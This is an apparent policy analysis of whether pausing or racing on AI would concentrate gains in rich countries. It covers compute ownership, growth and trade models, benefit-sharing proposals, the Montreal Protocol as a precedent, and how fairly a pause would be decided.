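A pause might keep today's leaders in front, but they could get much further ahead in an unrestrained race, in which firms and states build stronger AI as fast as they can. People who fear such a race expect a few rich countries to collect most of the income from AI, and some think one country could gain lasting power over the rest.

The United States leads in AI, and its government openly wants to win the race. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the nineteenth-century split between industrialising countries and everyone else. It then reviews what President Trump is doing to keep America ahead, including exporting American technology.

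### Economies of scale, profits and taxes

Two economists, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expect AI to produce "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries. A model costs a great deal to build and very little to copy. If it costs *F* to build and *c* each time someone uses it, the average cost over *n* uses is

*F* / *n* + *c*

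Suppose the fixed cost *F* is $10 billion and the cost per use *c* is one cent. A firm with a trillion uses has an average cost of 2 cents per use, while a firm with 100 billion uses has an average cost of 11 cents. The larger firm can charge less and still make a profit. It also collects more data from its users, which helps it improve the next model.

A race raises *F*. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data and analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Few firms outside the richest countries could raise that much.

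*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which leading companies attract talent, the talent brings in more funding, and the funding attracts more talent. It cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad.

Some governments can also tax the profits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that nearly all frontier AI companies and most of the chips are in a handful of rich countries, which can choose how to tax them. If an insurer in Nairobi replaced its clerks with an American model, Kenya would lose the clerks' income tax, and most of the AI company's profit would be taxable elsewhere. Poor countries could tax the use of AI instead, but that would raise other problems. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a government can tax the winners at home to compensate the losers, but no institution can do this across borders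 on the scale that AI might require.

### Where the chips and the revenue are now

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

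Ownership is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates could make up about a third of China's total compute.

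Some new data centres will be outside the United States, China and Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts these other countries' share of compute at about 11% by 2030. It lists announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that would together draw almost 24 gigawatts of power. India, with about 5 gigawatts, is the only lower-middle-income country on the list, and none is low-income.

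Revenue is also concentrated. The generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have most of the frontier market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was earning $40 billion a year and Anthropic $65 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, a commentary by the asset manager Evli. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two.

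AI companies can have large revenues without making a profit. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and two Chinese companies had each spent two to three times their revenue, though Anthropic has since reported two profitable quarters. Compute cost all three companies more than everything else combined, and much of their customers' money therefore went to chip owners and makers, which are also mostly American.

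### Would labour lose its value?

Poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI will make workers less valuable to the world economy, which would leave some poor countries worse off in absolute terms. In one of their models, output comes from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

Workers' share of income is 1 − *α*, so the wage is (1 − *α*) × (*K*/*L*)^*α*. Automation raises *α*, which increases output but gives workers a smaller share of it. If *K*/*L* is 2 and *α* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, output rises by 7% and the wage falls by 8%. If *K*/*L* is 10, capital is plentiful enough that the same rise in *α* increases output by 26% and the wage by 8%. A country that relies on selling its labour for income loses in the first case and gains in the second.

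This loss may not last, because people invest more when capital earns more, and wages can then recover. In the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off than before. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains and workers may stay poorer.

*What will AI do to global inequality*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a different result with another standard model of trade. It assumes that AI replaces educated workers first. In the model, their pay falls everywhere, and since rich countries have more of them, the gap in average wages between rich and poor countries narrows. The assumption fits the data on current AI. *The Jagged Global Economy*, the study of 141 countries, found that workforces in Europe and Central Asia are 50% more exposed to current AI than those in sub-Saharan Africa.

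Incomes still diverge in this model because the North owns most of the AI. Suppose 20 people live in the North and 80 in the South, and Northerners earn twice as much as Southerners. AI then brings everyone's wage to 50 and creates 5,000 in profits, of which the North gets 80%, the share the post assumes. Each Northerner receives another 200 and each Southerner another 12.5. Incomes are then 250 and 62.5, so the ratio has risen from two to four even though wages are equal.

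Using the post's numbers, the South would have to receive about two-thirds of AI profits to keep the income gap from growing. It now owns a low single-digit share of AI capital. Hosting a foreign company's data centre would help little, since rent and electricity payments stay much the same however valuable the AI becomes. The South still gets richer in this model, but more slowly than the North.

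The two models disagree mainly about which workers AI replaces. Poor countries' wages catch up with those in rich countries if AI does office work, but poor countries lose exports if robots do factory work such as sewing shirts. Neither model is a forecast. The trade model assumes that the same kind of worker earns the same everywhere, which is false, and that skills explain the whole income gap between countries, when they explain about half. If AI helps educated workers instead of replacing them, their pay rises and the gap between countries grows.

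### The UNDP and the Council on Foreign Relations

The United Nations Development Programme also expects AI to widen the gap unless governments act. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a summary of its report on Asia and the Pacific, describes two kinds of inequality:

- A *capability gap*: six economies in the region have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms between them, while about a quarter of the region's people are offline. Fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.
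- A *vulnerability gap*: the people with the least protection face the most disruption. In one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

This is better evidence that countries are unequally prepared than that speed makes matters worse. People were offline before ChatGPT existed, and a pause would not connect them. The UNDP wants governments to teach digital skills, share compute and data with their neighbours, and choose tools that suit local conditions, but it does not ask for a slowdown. Its figures on use are also mixed. Nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, but in many low-income countries only about 5% of people use AI.

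Catch-up growth was already getting harder for reasons unrelated to AI. *The End of Convergence*, published in November 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how dozens of developing countries grew faster per person than rich ones between 2000 and 2015. High commodity prices, foreign investment and a place in global supply chains drove that growth.

In the report, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that earlier successes in East Asia also depended on the Cold War. The United States gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan aid, technology and access to its market, and mostly tolerated their protectionism because it needed them as allies. Today's poor countries cannot count on such treatment, and security rules, climate regulations and rich countries' subsidies make it harder for them to export their way out of poverty. If Liu is right, slowing AI would leave much of this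 problem unsolved, though a race could remove some of the export opportunities that remain.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The most extreme version of the argument assumes that AI can do most work, including research and building robots. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leading country could then produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. It calls its conclusions tentative.

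At present a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster than a smaller one. But if output can buy more AI workers, who produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's simplest example, the size of an economy after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.01. They start out growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger one is six times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is 51 times the size. (The formula gives an infinite economy in year 50, so it can't hold for ever.)

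Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during its industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

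Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover, which helped China and Japan grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Forethought also expects AI companies to compete for customers abroad. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

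A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would be easier than that, because once AI does the research, no human employee will know the secrets and be able to leak them or take them to a rival. The commenter thinks a head start of years would certainly be enough, and one of months might be, if other countries didn't attack or impose a strict embargo.

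Even a temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world's output when the rest became usable might claim 90% of that energy, or more if the first to arrive could take everything. Other countries could later copy its technology, but the resources would already be taken.

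Forethought considers it unlikely, though not absurd, that a single company could do the same. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots would need nine doublings to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it had nine months before a rival caught up, its machines would have to double every month. Forethought guessed that doubling would initially take about a year, but later added that faster doubling had become more plausible.

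### What competition has done so far

Korinek and Stiglitz compared AI producers to village cobblers in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*. The best cobbler in a village can mend only a few more shoes than the next best, but if she could mend an unlimited number, everyone would go to her. Korinek and Stiglitz expected the best AI firm to win its market in the same way.

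That has not happened. In March 2023 only OpenAI had a model as strong as GPT-4. Several American and Chinese companies have since passed that level, and customers can switch between them easily. Chinese AI companies are cutting prices steeply while American ones sell expensive premium models, according to TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026). Evli reports that Chinese models' share on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by only six to seven months in cybersecurity.

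Competition among AI sellers passes gains on to users. Penda's clinics in Nairobi paid four cents per patient for AI advice. If that advice were worth a dollar per patient, the clinics and their patients would keep 96 cents of the value, wherever the seller was based. The forum post on trade acknowledges in a footnote that if sellers competed until prices fell to about the cost of electricity, users would get the surplus and the large AI profits in its model would disappear. However, it predicts that sellers will keep enough market power for those profits to remain.

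Today's low prices may not last, since firms often lose money while they compete for a market. But people have predicted lasting monopolies and been wrong. The US government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising computers and dropped the case in 1982, when smaller machines from other firms were already weakening its position. Google's dominance of internet search, however, has lasted much longer.

IBM's main successors, Microsoft, Intel and Apple, were also American. Competition can therefore keep prices low for a clinic in Kampala without bringing any of the profits to Uganda, though this is still better for Uganda than a monopoly.

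A country can grow richer from AI without owning the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using AI in late 2025, behind countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Those two build few frontier models but have invested heavily in internet access and skills. Both are rich, however, so their example doesn't show that poor countries could afford to do the same.

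### Speed or ownership?

Faster growth makes a fixed lag produce a larger income gap, which is how Coefficient Giving gets from a ten-year lag to a fivefold gap. But if growth is just as fast after a pause, the same gap opens later. A race does more lasting damage only if it lengthens the lag or lets the leader take something that others can't get back. The lag could also lengthen if machine costs fell more slowly over the long term, as happened in Latham-Proença's model.

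| Mechanism | In a race | During a halt to training |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | New models cost more, so fewer firms can build them | Rivals catch up, but the same companies own the data centres |
| Profits and taxes | Grow faster in the countries that own AI | Grow more slowly in the same countries |
| Labour | Loses value sooner where AI replaces workers | Loses value later, unless current AI can already replace them |
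| Research that speeds itself up | A small lead can become a large one | Stops, if the halt also covers research inside firms |
| Lasting control | The leader may act before others can agree on rules | Governments get time to agree, if they use it |

The distribution of profits depends more on who owns AI than on how fast it is developed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that AI services will be distributed even more unequally than capital, which is already distributed far more unequally than skills. It also predicts that, unless governments intervene, inequality within each of these three will stay about the same as the economy grows. On that view, overall inequality rises because a larger share of income goes to the owners of AI. A pause would delay this shift, but it would not give a poor country such as Malawi any ownership of AI.

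Government policy can also widen the gap between countries, however fast AI develops. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) presents a model in which political barriers to investment increase the differences between countries in AI adoption, productivity and welfare. A race gives governments more reason to put up such barriers, but a slowdown with export controls would also keep them in place.

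On current evidence, the concentration of gains depends more on ownership and policy than on speed. The main exception is AI research that speeds itself up, which could give one country a lead that no other could match. A later agreement on sharing the gains might then come too late. Of the measures under discussion, limiting this kind of research would do the most to prevent such a lead, while only delaying the release of finished models would do little.

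Several observations could show whether this judgement is wrong:

- *How far followers trail.* If AI progress speeds up and open-weight models fall from six months behind to two years behind, leaders are probably improving faster than others can copy. If the lag stays at six months, copying is keeping up, though each month may be worth more.
- *Prices compared with running costs.* If the leaders' prices rise well above their costs as progress speeds up, even with several sellers in the market, speed is probably giving them market power. If prices rise only where governments shut out rivals, policy is the likelier cause.
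- *Incomes in countries with similar AI use.* If countries that own shares in chip makers or AI companies gain much more than equally heavy users that own none, ownership matters more than access.
- *Who uses the chips.* Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute but could take a much larger share within a few years. A sharp rise as AI takes over their research would support the fear that a lead feeds on itself.

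A slowdown would be the clearest test of whether speed drives this concentration. If AI companies agreed to slow their work in 2027 and the five largest owners' share of compute still climbed well above 71%, speed could not be the main reason the share is growing.

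## How could a pause keep its costs off poor countries, and what do their governments ask for?

Slowing AI would not by itself give a poor country such as Malawi any share of the income from AI. The cost of a pause to such a country therefore depends partly on benefit sharing, which means arrangements that give other countries access to AI, the means to build it, or a share of the income from it. Poor countries' governments have asked for each of these, and for a say in the rules, usually assuming that AI will keep advancing.

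### Access, money and a say

The broadest demand for access came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first global AI summit held in a developing country. Participants declared that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They also agreed that AI resources should be cheaper and easier to get, and that this requires good digital infrastructure and affordable connections (Business Today, 2026).

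The New Delhi Declaration had 86 signatories at first, including the United States and China. It was easy to sign because it contained no concrete commitments, and critics called it too generic, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision* lists several accompanying projects, including a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources and a "commons" for spreading successful applications across countries. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary, so a clinic in Malawi couldn't use them to demand a lower price.

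Requests for money have been more specific. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, financed by governments, investors and philanthropists. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion to help developing countries acquire basic skills, data and affordable computing power.

Poor countries have had the least success in getting a say. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on governing AI and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none.

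The appeal for control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 had a similar imbalance. On the World Bank's July 2025 list, 15 of the 20 countries behind it at launch were high-income and four were upper-middle-income (Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye). Kenya was the only lower-middle-income country, and no low-income country took part. The text on the Finnish president's website does address poor countries' concerns. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate AI in every region, but they did not mention who would pay.

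Poor countries did have seats when Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the UN Security Council two days later. Its 15 members in 2026 included Pakistan, Somalia, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can veto its decisions.

### Who wants a moratorium?

None of these requests is for a pause. Within poor countries, the stronger demands have come mainly from individuals and civil society. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, backed a global moratorium in October. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced a call for "red lines" at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow.

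Officials have sometimes joined such calls. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, list Ressa and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, among the signatories of their 2026 call. It urged governments to manage AI for the public good, according to Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026). Kenya is also adopting AI in agriculture, so its officials evidently think tighter control is compatible with wider use.

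People in poorer countries seem more favourable to AI than people in rich ones. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. But only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Neither survey is strong evidence of how people would vote on a pause, because neither asked about one, and someone who trusts a chatbot today might still support a halt to building something far more powerful.

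### Why would the leaders share anything?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives for benefit sharing. Some supporters want to reduce poverty, and others want poor countries to shape their own technology instead of depending on foreign systems. The third motive is strategic, and it matters most for a pause because leading AI states share it. They could give countries access to AI in return for following safety rules, or to win allies and customers. Officials in the Trump administration have supported spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence.

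The leading states have a stronger strategic motive to help other countries if they need those countries to enforce a pause, for example by refusing to host a banned training run. India could ask for a lot in return for its cooperation, but Malawi couldn't because it has no large data centre.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities or intensify the competition that makes AI development unsafe. The risk depends on what a country receives. Money for power lines is fairly safe. Access to a model through a company's servers is riskier, but the company can watch for misuse and block an account. Nobody can take back a downloaded model or a training method once a country has it.

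The safer forms of access also leave poor countries more dependent, because they let a company block governments as well as terrorists. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi, which would be harder for a small clinic to do.

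### Leaving existing and smaller models alone

The least burdensome way to protect poor countries is to limit a pause to the largest training runs. This would exempt every current model and nearly all of the small, adapted tools that the World Bank recommends, and the leading states would give up almost nothing by allowing it.

The exemption becomes less safe as algorithms improve. Suppose it now takes 10²⁶ operations to train a model with an ability that governments want to prevent, and they exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model with that ability will qualify for the exemption in about two years. For a longer pause, governments would have to lower the threshold or test smaller models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Testing would be better for a developer in Lagos who is building a maths tutor, provided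 the tests were cheap.

An exemption lets firms keep selling their current models but doesn't oblige them to. Governments could add a guarantee of access, with firms promising to keep those models available in poor countries at no more than today's price. Firms could also leave a copy with a trusted third party in case they went bankrupt. Clinics that build their work around one model would benefit most, since they would lose time if it disappeared. At the four cents per patient that Penda paid, AI advice for 10 million visits would cost $400,000.

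Such a guarantee might be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama are already available in most countries, and firms have a commercial reason to keep selling them. A strict guarantee could also be dangerous if researchers discovered a serious flaw in a model. Firms would need the right to withdraw the model, and users would need an independent body to check that the flaw was real.

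### Shared computing power

Governments or donors could also build data centres for several countries to share, giving universities and start-ups cheap access to their chips. India already does something similar domestically. By late 2025, its national AI programme offered about 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour each.

A much smaller centre would be useful elsewhere. The chips for one with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would cost $30 million at $30,000 apiece, before buildings, electricity and staff. At a tenth of the chips' theoretical speed, the centre could produce more than 20 million answers a day from the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. It would be of little use for cheating on a pause, because even at 40% of full speed it would take nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

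India's 38,000 chips could do the same run in about 11 weeks if each were that fast and they all worked together, but they are spread among many providers. The comparison suggests sharing many small centres freely and requiring inspections for large ones.

The cost is a bigger problem for most poor governments. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. Chips also go out of date within a few years, and they can't run during a power cut. A country with few AI developers would probably do better to rent computing power abroad and spend the money on electricity.

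### A fund or a tax

Money is the most flexible form of compensation, because a government could spend it on clinics, schools or cash payments if its people needed those more than AI. The leading states could pay into a fund according to their share of the world's AI compute, or AI firms could pay according to their revenue.

Guterres's $3 billion would be about 1.7% of the generative AI industry's annual revenue, estimated at $175 billion in June 2026, but only 75 cents for each of the roughly 4 billion people in poor countries. Under the International Monetary Fund's forecast, a one-year delay would cost someone with an income of $1,000 roughly $4 a year. Paying everyone in poor countries that amount would take $16 billion annually, or 9% of the industry's revenue. Under full automation, the loss would eventually reach 15% of income, which a fund of this size could not cover.

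In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI firms to give away part of their profits if those became extremely large. Profits might never get that large during a pause, in which case the clause would pay nothing while poor countries were waiting. A levy on revenue would raise money from the first year, since firms would still be selling their existing models. Firms losing money would object, and they could raise prices to cover the levy.

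Rich countries' parliaments might also stop paying after an election. Dennis and colleagues mention shares in AI companies as another way to pass on the proceeds. A country that owned shares would not have to ask for money every year, though it would lose money if their price fell.

#### Taxing AI where people use it

Poor countries can raise some money without anyone's agreement by taxing AI services that their residents buy from abroad. Kenya already taxes foreign digital companies this way. It treats 10% of their sales to Kenyans as profit and taxes that profit at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales. If Kenyans spent $100 million a year on foreign AI, the tax would raise $3 million.

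That is too little to replace the income tax lost if many clerks lose their jobs. A higher rate would raise more but could drive away users. In 2018 Uganda began charging people about five cents a day to use social media, and the number of internet subscriptions fell by about 2.5 million within three months. A tax on each token that a model processes could exempt schools and clinics, but it would be hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

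Taxes on foreign technology companies can also provoke the countries where those companies are based. President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries that taxed digital services, and India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising that April. A pause agreement could protect poor countries by recognising their right to tax AI use. Rich countries could instead tax AI use at home, where there are many more users, and pass on a share of the revenue. This would raise far more, but poor countries would again depend on rich ones to keep paying.

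### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have previously compensated poor countries for giving up a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries, which had used most of these chemicals, had to stop first, while developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got a grace period.

| Chemicals | Main deadline for rich countries | Main deadline for developing countries |
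|---|---|---|
| CFCs, in old refrigerators and spray cans | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| HCFCs, the first replacements | Nearly all gone by 2020 | Nearly all gone by 2030 |
| HFCs, later replacements that warm the climate | Cut by 85% by 2036 | Cut by 80–85% by 2045 or 2047 |

The extra time did not persuade China and India to join the treaty. Both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy refrigerators, and CFCs were the cheap way to make them. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. If new equipment cost a refrigerator factory $600,000 and the replacement chemical added $50,000 a year for two years, the fund could pay the factory $700,000. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

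Rich countries have since paid about $5 billion into the fund and promised $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The fund was only partly responsible for this progress, since chemical companies found affordable replacements, but it made the switch possible for factories that could not have paid for it.

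Countries would be harder to compensate for an AI pause than for the CFC phase-out. Manufacturers could make refrigerators without CFCs, but a nurse would have no substitute for an AI model that was never built. The fund could also use invoices to establish the cost of new machinery, whereas losses from a pause would not appear on any invoice. An AI fund would probably have to pay countries by a simple formula, such as one based on population and income, and would overpay some and underpay others.

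The poorest countries also have less bargaining power than China and India had in 1990. Those two countries could have undone everyone else's efforts to protect the ozone layer by using enough refrigerators with CFCs. Malawi's refusal to join an AI pause would have little effect, at least until it could host a large data centre.

#### Would later deadlines work for AI?

Ozone loss depends on the total amount of the chemicals in the air, so the world could tolerate some late use in developing countries. But a single training run might be enough to create a dangerous AI system. If poor countries were allowed to exceed the threshold for ten more years, American or Chinese firms might move their training there. Most poor countries would gain nothing from the exception, because they couldn't afford such a run.

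The Montreal Protocol still lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as developing countries, although both are rich. An AI treaty that copied this list would exempt some of the largest data centres planned outside the United States and China. To avoid this, a grace period should end when a country's income or compute passes a set level.

Later deadlines make more sense for administrative rules than for the training halt itself. A poor country could join the halt immediately but take five more years to set up a licensing office or a system for reporting accidents. Some accidents would go unreported in the meantime, but that is a smaller risk than an uncontrolled training run.

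Cheating was also easier to detect under the ozone treaty than it would be under an AI pause. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI fund would need to make payments conditional on inspections.

### Who would decide when a pause ends?

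The Multilateral Fund gives poor countries as much say as rich ones over its money. Seven developing and seven rich countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. An AI pause could use the same rule, so that neither group could extend or end the pause alone.

The leading states would be reluctant to give poor countries a veto over their own companies, and would fear delay in an emergency. Different rules for starting and extending a pause would reduce both problems. A few states with the relevant technology could start one within days, for six months at most, and any extension would need a majority of the leading states and a majority of the poor countries. Poor countries could then refuse to extend a pause they found too costly, though the leading states could still ignore the vote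 or withdraw.

Seats on technical committees may matter just as much. In the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, November 2026), policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. If a pause ends when a model passes an evaluation, the people who design the evaluation largely decide how long the pause lasts. Experts from Nigeria or Bangladesh might insist on tests in Hausa or Bengali. Dennis and colleagues want poor and middle-income countries to take part in AI governance generally, not only in talks about benefit sharing. They suggest the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one possible place for those talks.

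Governments don't always represent their poorest citizens, though. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot. If everyone had an equal chance of being chosen, about half of the members would come from poor countries, whereas one of the 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal is poor.

Something like this has happened once on a small scale. In 2021 the Global Assembly on the climate brought together 100 people from around the world online, with interpreters, and presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments had no duty to act on it. An assembly on AI would have the same weakness unless a treaty gave it a formal role, such as a vote on whether to extend a pause. Its members would also depend heavily on whichever experts the organisers invited. It would be better suited to questions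 about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medicines, than to judging whether a particular model is safe.

### What a country could do with the time

A pause also gives poor countries time to prepare for more capable AI. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Rafael Latham-Proença, whose growth model produced the estimate of a 15% loss, advises poor countries to prepare by helping their own firms acquire as many productive machines with AI as possible. He assumes that AI will transform the leading economies and does not discuss a pause.

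He expects this to be difficult. As robots take over export work, poor countries will earn fewer dollars to pay for foreign machines, and their firms will have fewer demanding customers to learn from. Borrowing will also cost them more as investment moves to the leading economies. Most people in the Democratic Republic of Congo work in agriculture and lack roads, trucks and houses, so AI that does office work will not help them much. Low investment keeps such a country's output low, which leaves it little to invest the next year.

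If he is right, the years before AI takes off are the best time to buy machines, because exports still earn dollars and credit is still relatively cheap. A pause would lengthen that period. Tadepalli (2026) summarises the idea in *Six takes on AI and global development*, with examples such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots, and identifies finance as the main obstacle.

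Cheaper credit can substantially reduce what firms pay to automate. Suppose a firm borrows $50,000 for a machine and repays the loan over ten years. It pays about $9,960 a year at 15% interest and about $6,480 at 5%, which is 35% less. If loan payments were the whole cost of using the machine, the country's cost disadvantage in Latham-Proença's earlier model would fall from 10 to 6.5. With machine costs halving every three years, the country would adopt automation about 1.9 years sooner, which would more than make up for a one-year pause. The true gain would be smaller because electricity and repairs also cost money. A development bank could offer such loans or guarantee part of them, but it would lose money when firms failed to repay.

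Small farmers may not need to buy machines. Hello Tractor, a company that began in Nigeria, lets farmers hire a tractor by the hour from its owner. They could hire crop-spraying drones the same way.

Latham-Proença thinks each government should find out exactly what stops its firms from investing, since the answer will vary. A firm with cheap credit may still lack electricity, or its market may be too small to justify a machine. He disagrees with three other common proposals: buying shares in frontier AI companies, leaving everything to the market, and sending more workers abroad. But shares and machines are compatible, since a fund that gave Malawi shares in AI companies could provide income to pay for machines.

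Grigorian recommends a cheaper approach for governments already deep in debt. Instead of subsidising an AI industry, they should govern better and make it easier for businesses to use AI productively. This would be useful with or without a pause, and even if AI turned out to be less powerful than Latham-Proença expects. Latham-Proença himself cites the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who consider annual growth of 4–5% in the leading economies more reasonable to expect than growth above 10%. If growth rose from 2% to 4.5%, a one-year delay would cost about 2.5% of income.

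Buying machines early carries a risk too. If a Kenyan warehouse company took out a ten-year loan for robots in 2027 and a pause ended in 2029, its competitors could then be buying much better robots for half the price. Shorter loans and leases would limit the loss, and roads and power lines would keep their value whichever robots came next.

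## Would rich and poor countries choose the same pause, and which choice would be fair?

Any pause trades some growth for some safety. Rich and poor countries may want different amounts of each, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person and because AI would reach the two groups of countries at different times. A choice that suits one side isn't necessarily fair to the other, and philosophers disagree about how to judge fairness.

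### How income changes the choice

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) studies how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth, starting from the price people put on their own safety. Suppose 10,000 American workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work for another $1,000 in pay. On average, one dies, and together they receive $10 million. Jones uses that figure as the value of the remaining life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

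The ratio is lower for poorer people. Jones often uses logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being at any income. If *c* is a person's consumption as a fraction of the American average, a year of life is worth this many years of that person's consumption:

*v* = 6 + ln *c*

For someone with a twentieth of the American average, about $2,000 a year, *v* is 3, so a year of life is worth about $6,000 to them.

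Now suppose that both people could have 10% more to spend for good, in return for a probability *q* of dying at once. They break even when

(1 − *q*) × (*v* + ln 1.1) = *v*

The American would accept a risk of up to 1.6%, and the poorer person up to 3.1%. By the same reasoning, if a pause permanently lowered everyone's income by 1%, the American would want it if it cut the risk of death by more than 0.17 percentage points. The poorer person would want a cut of at least 0.33 points.

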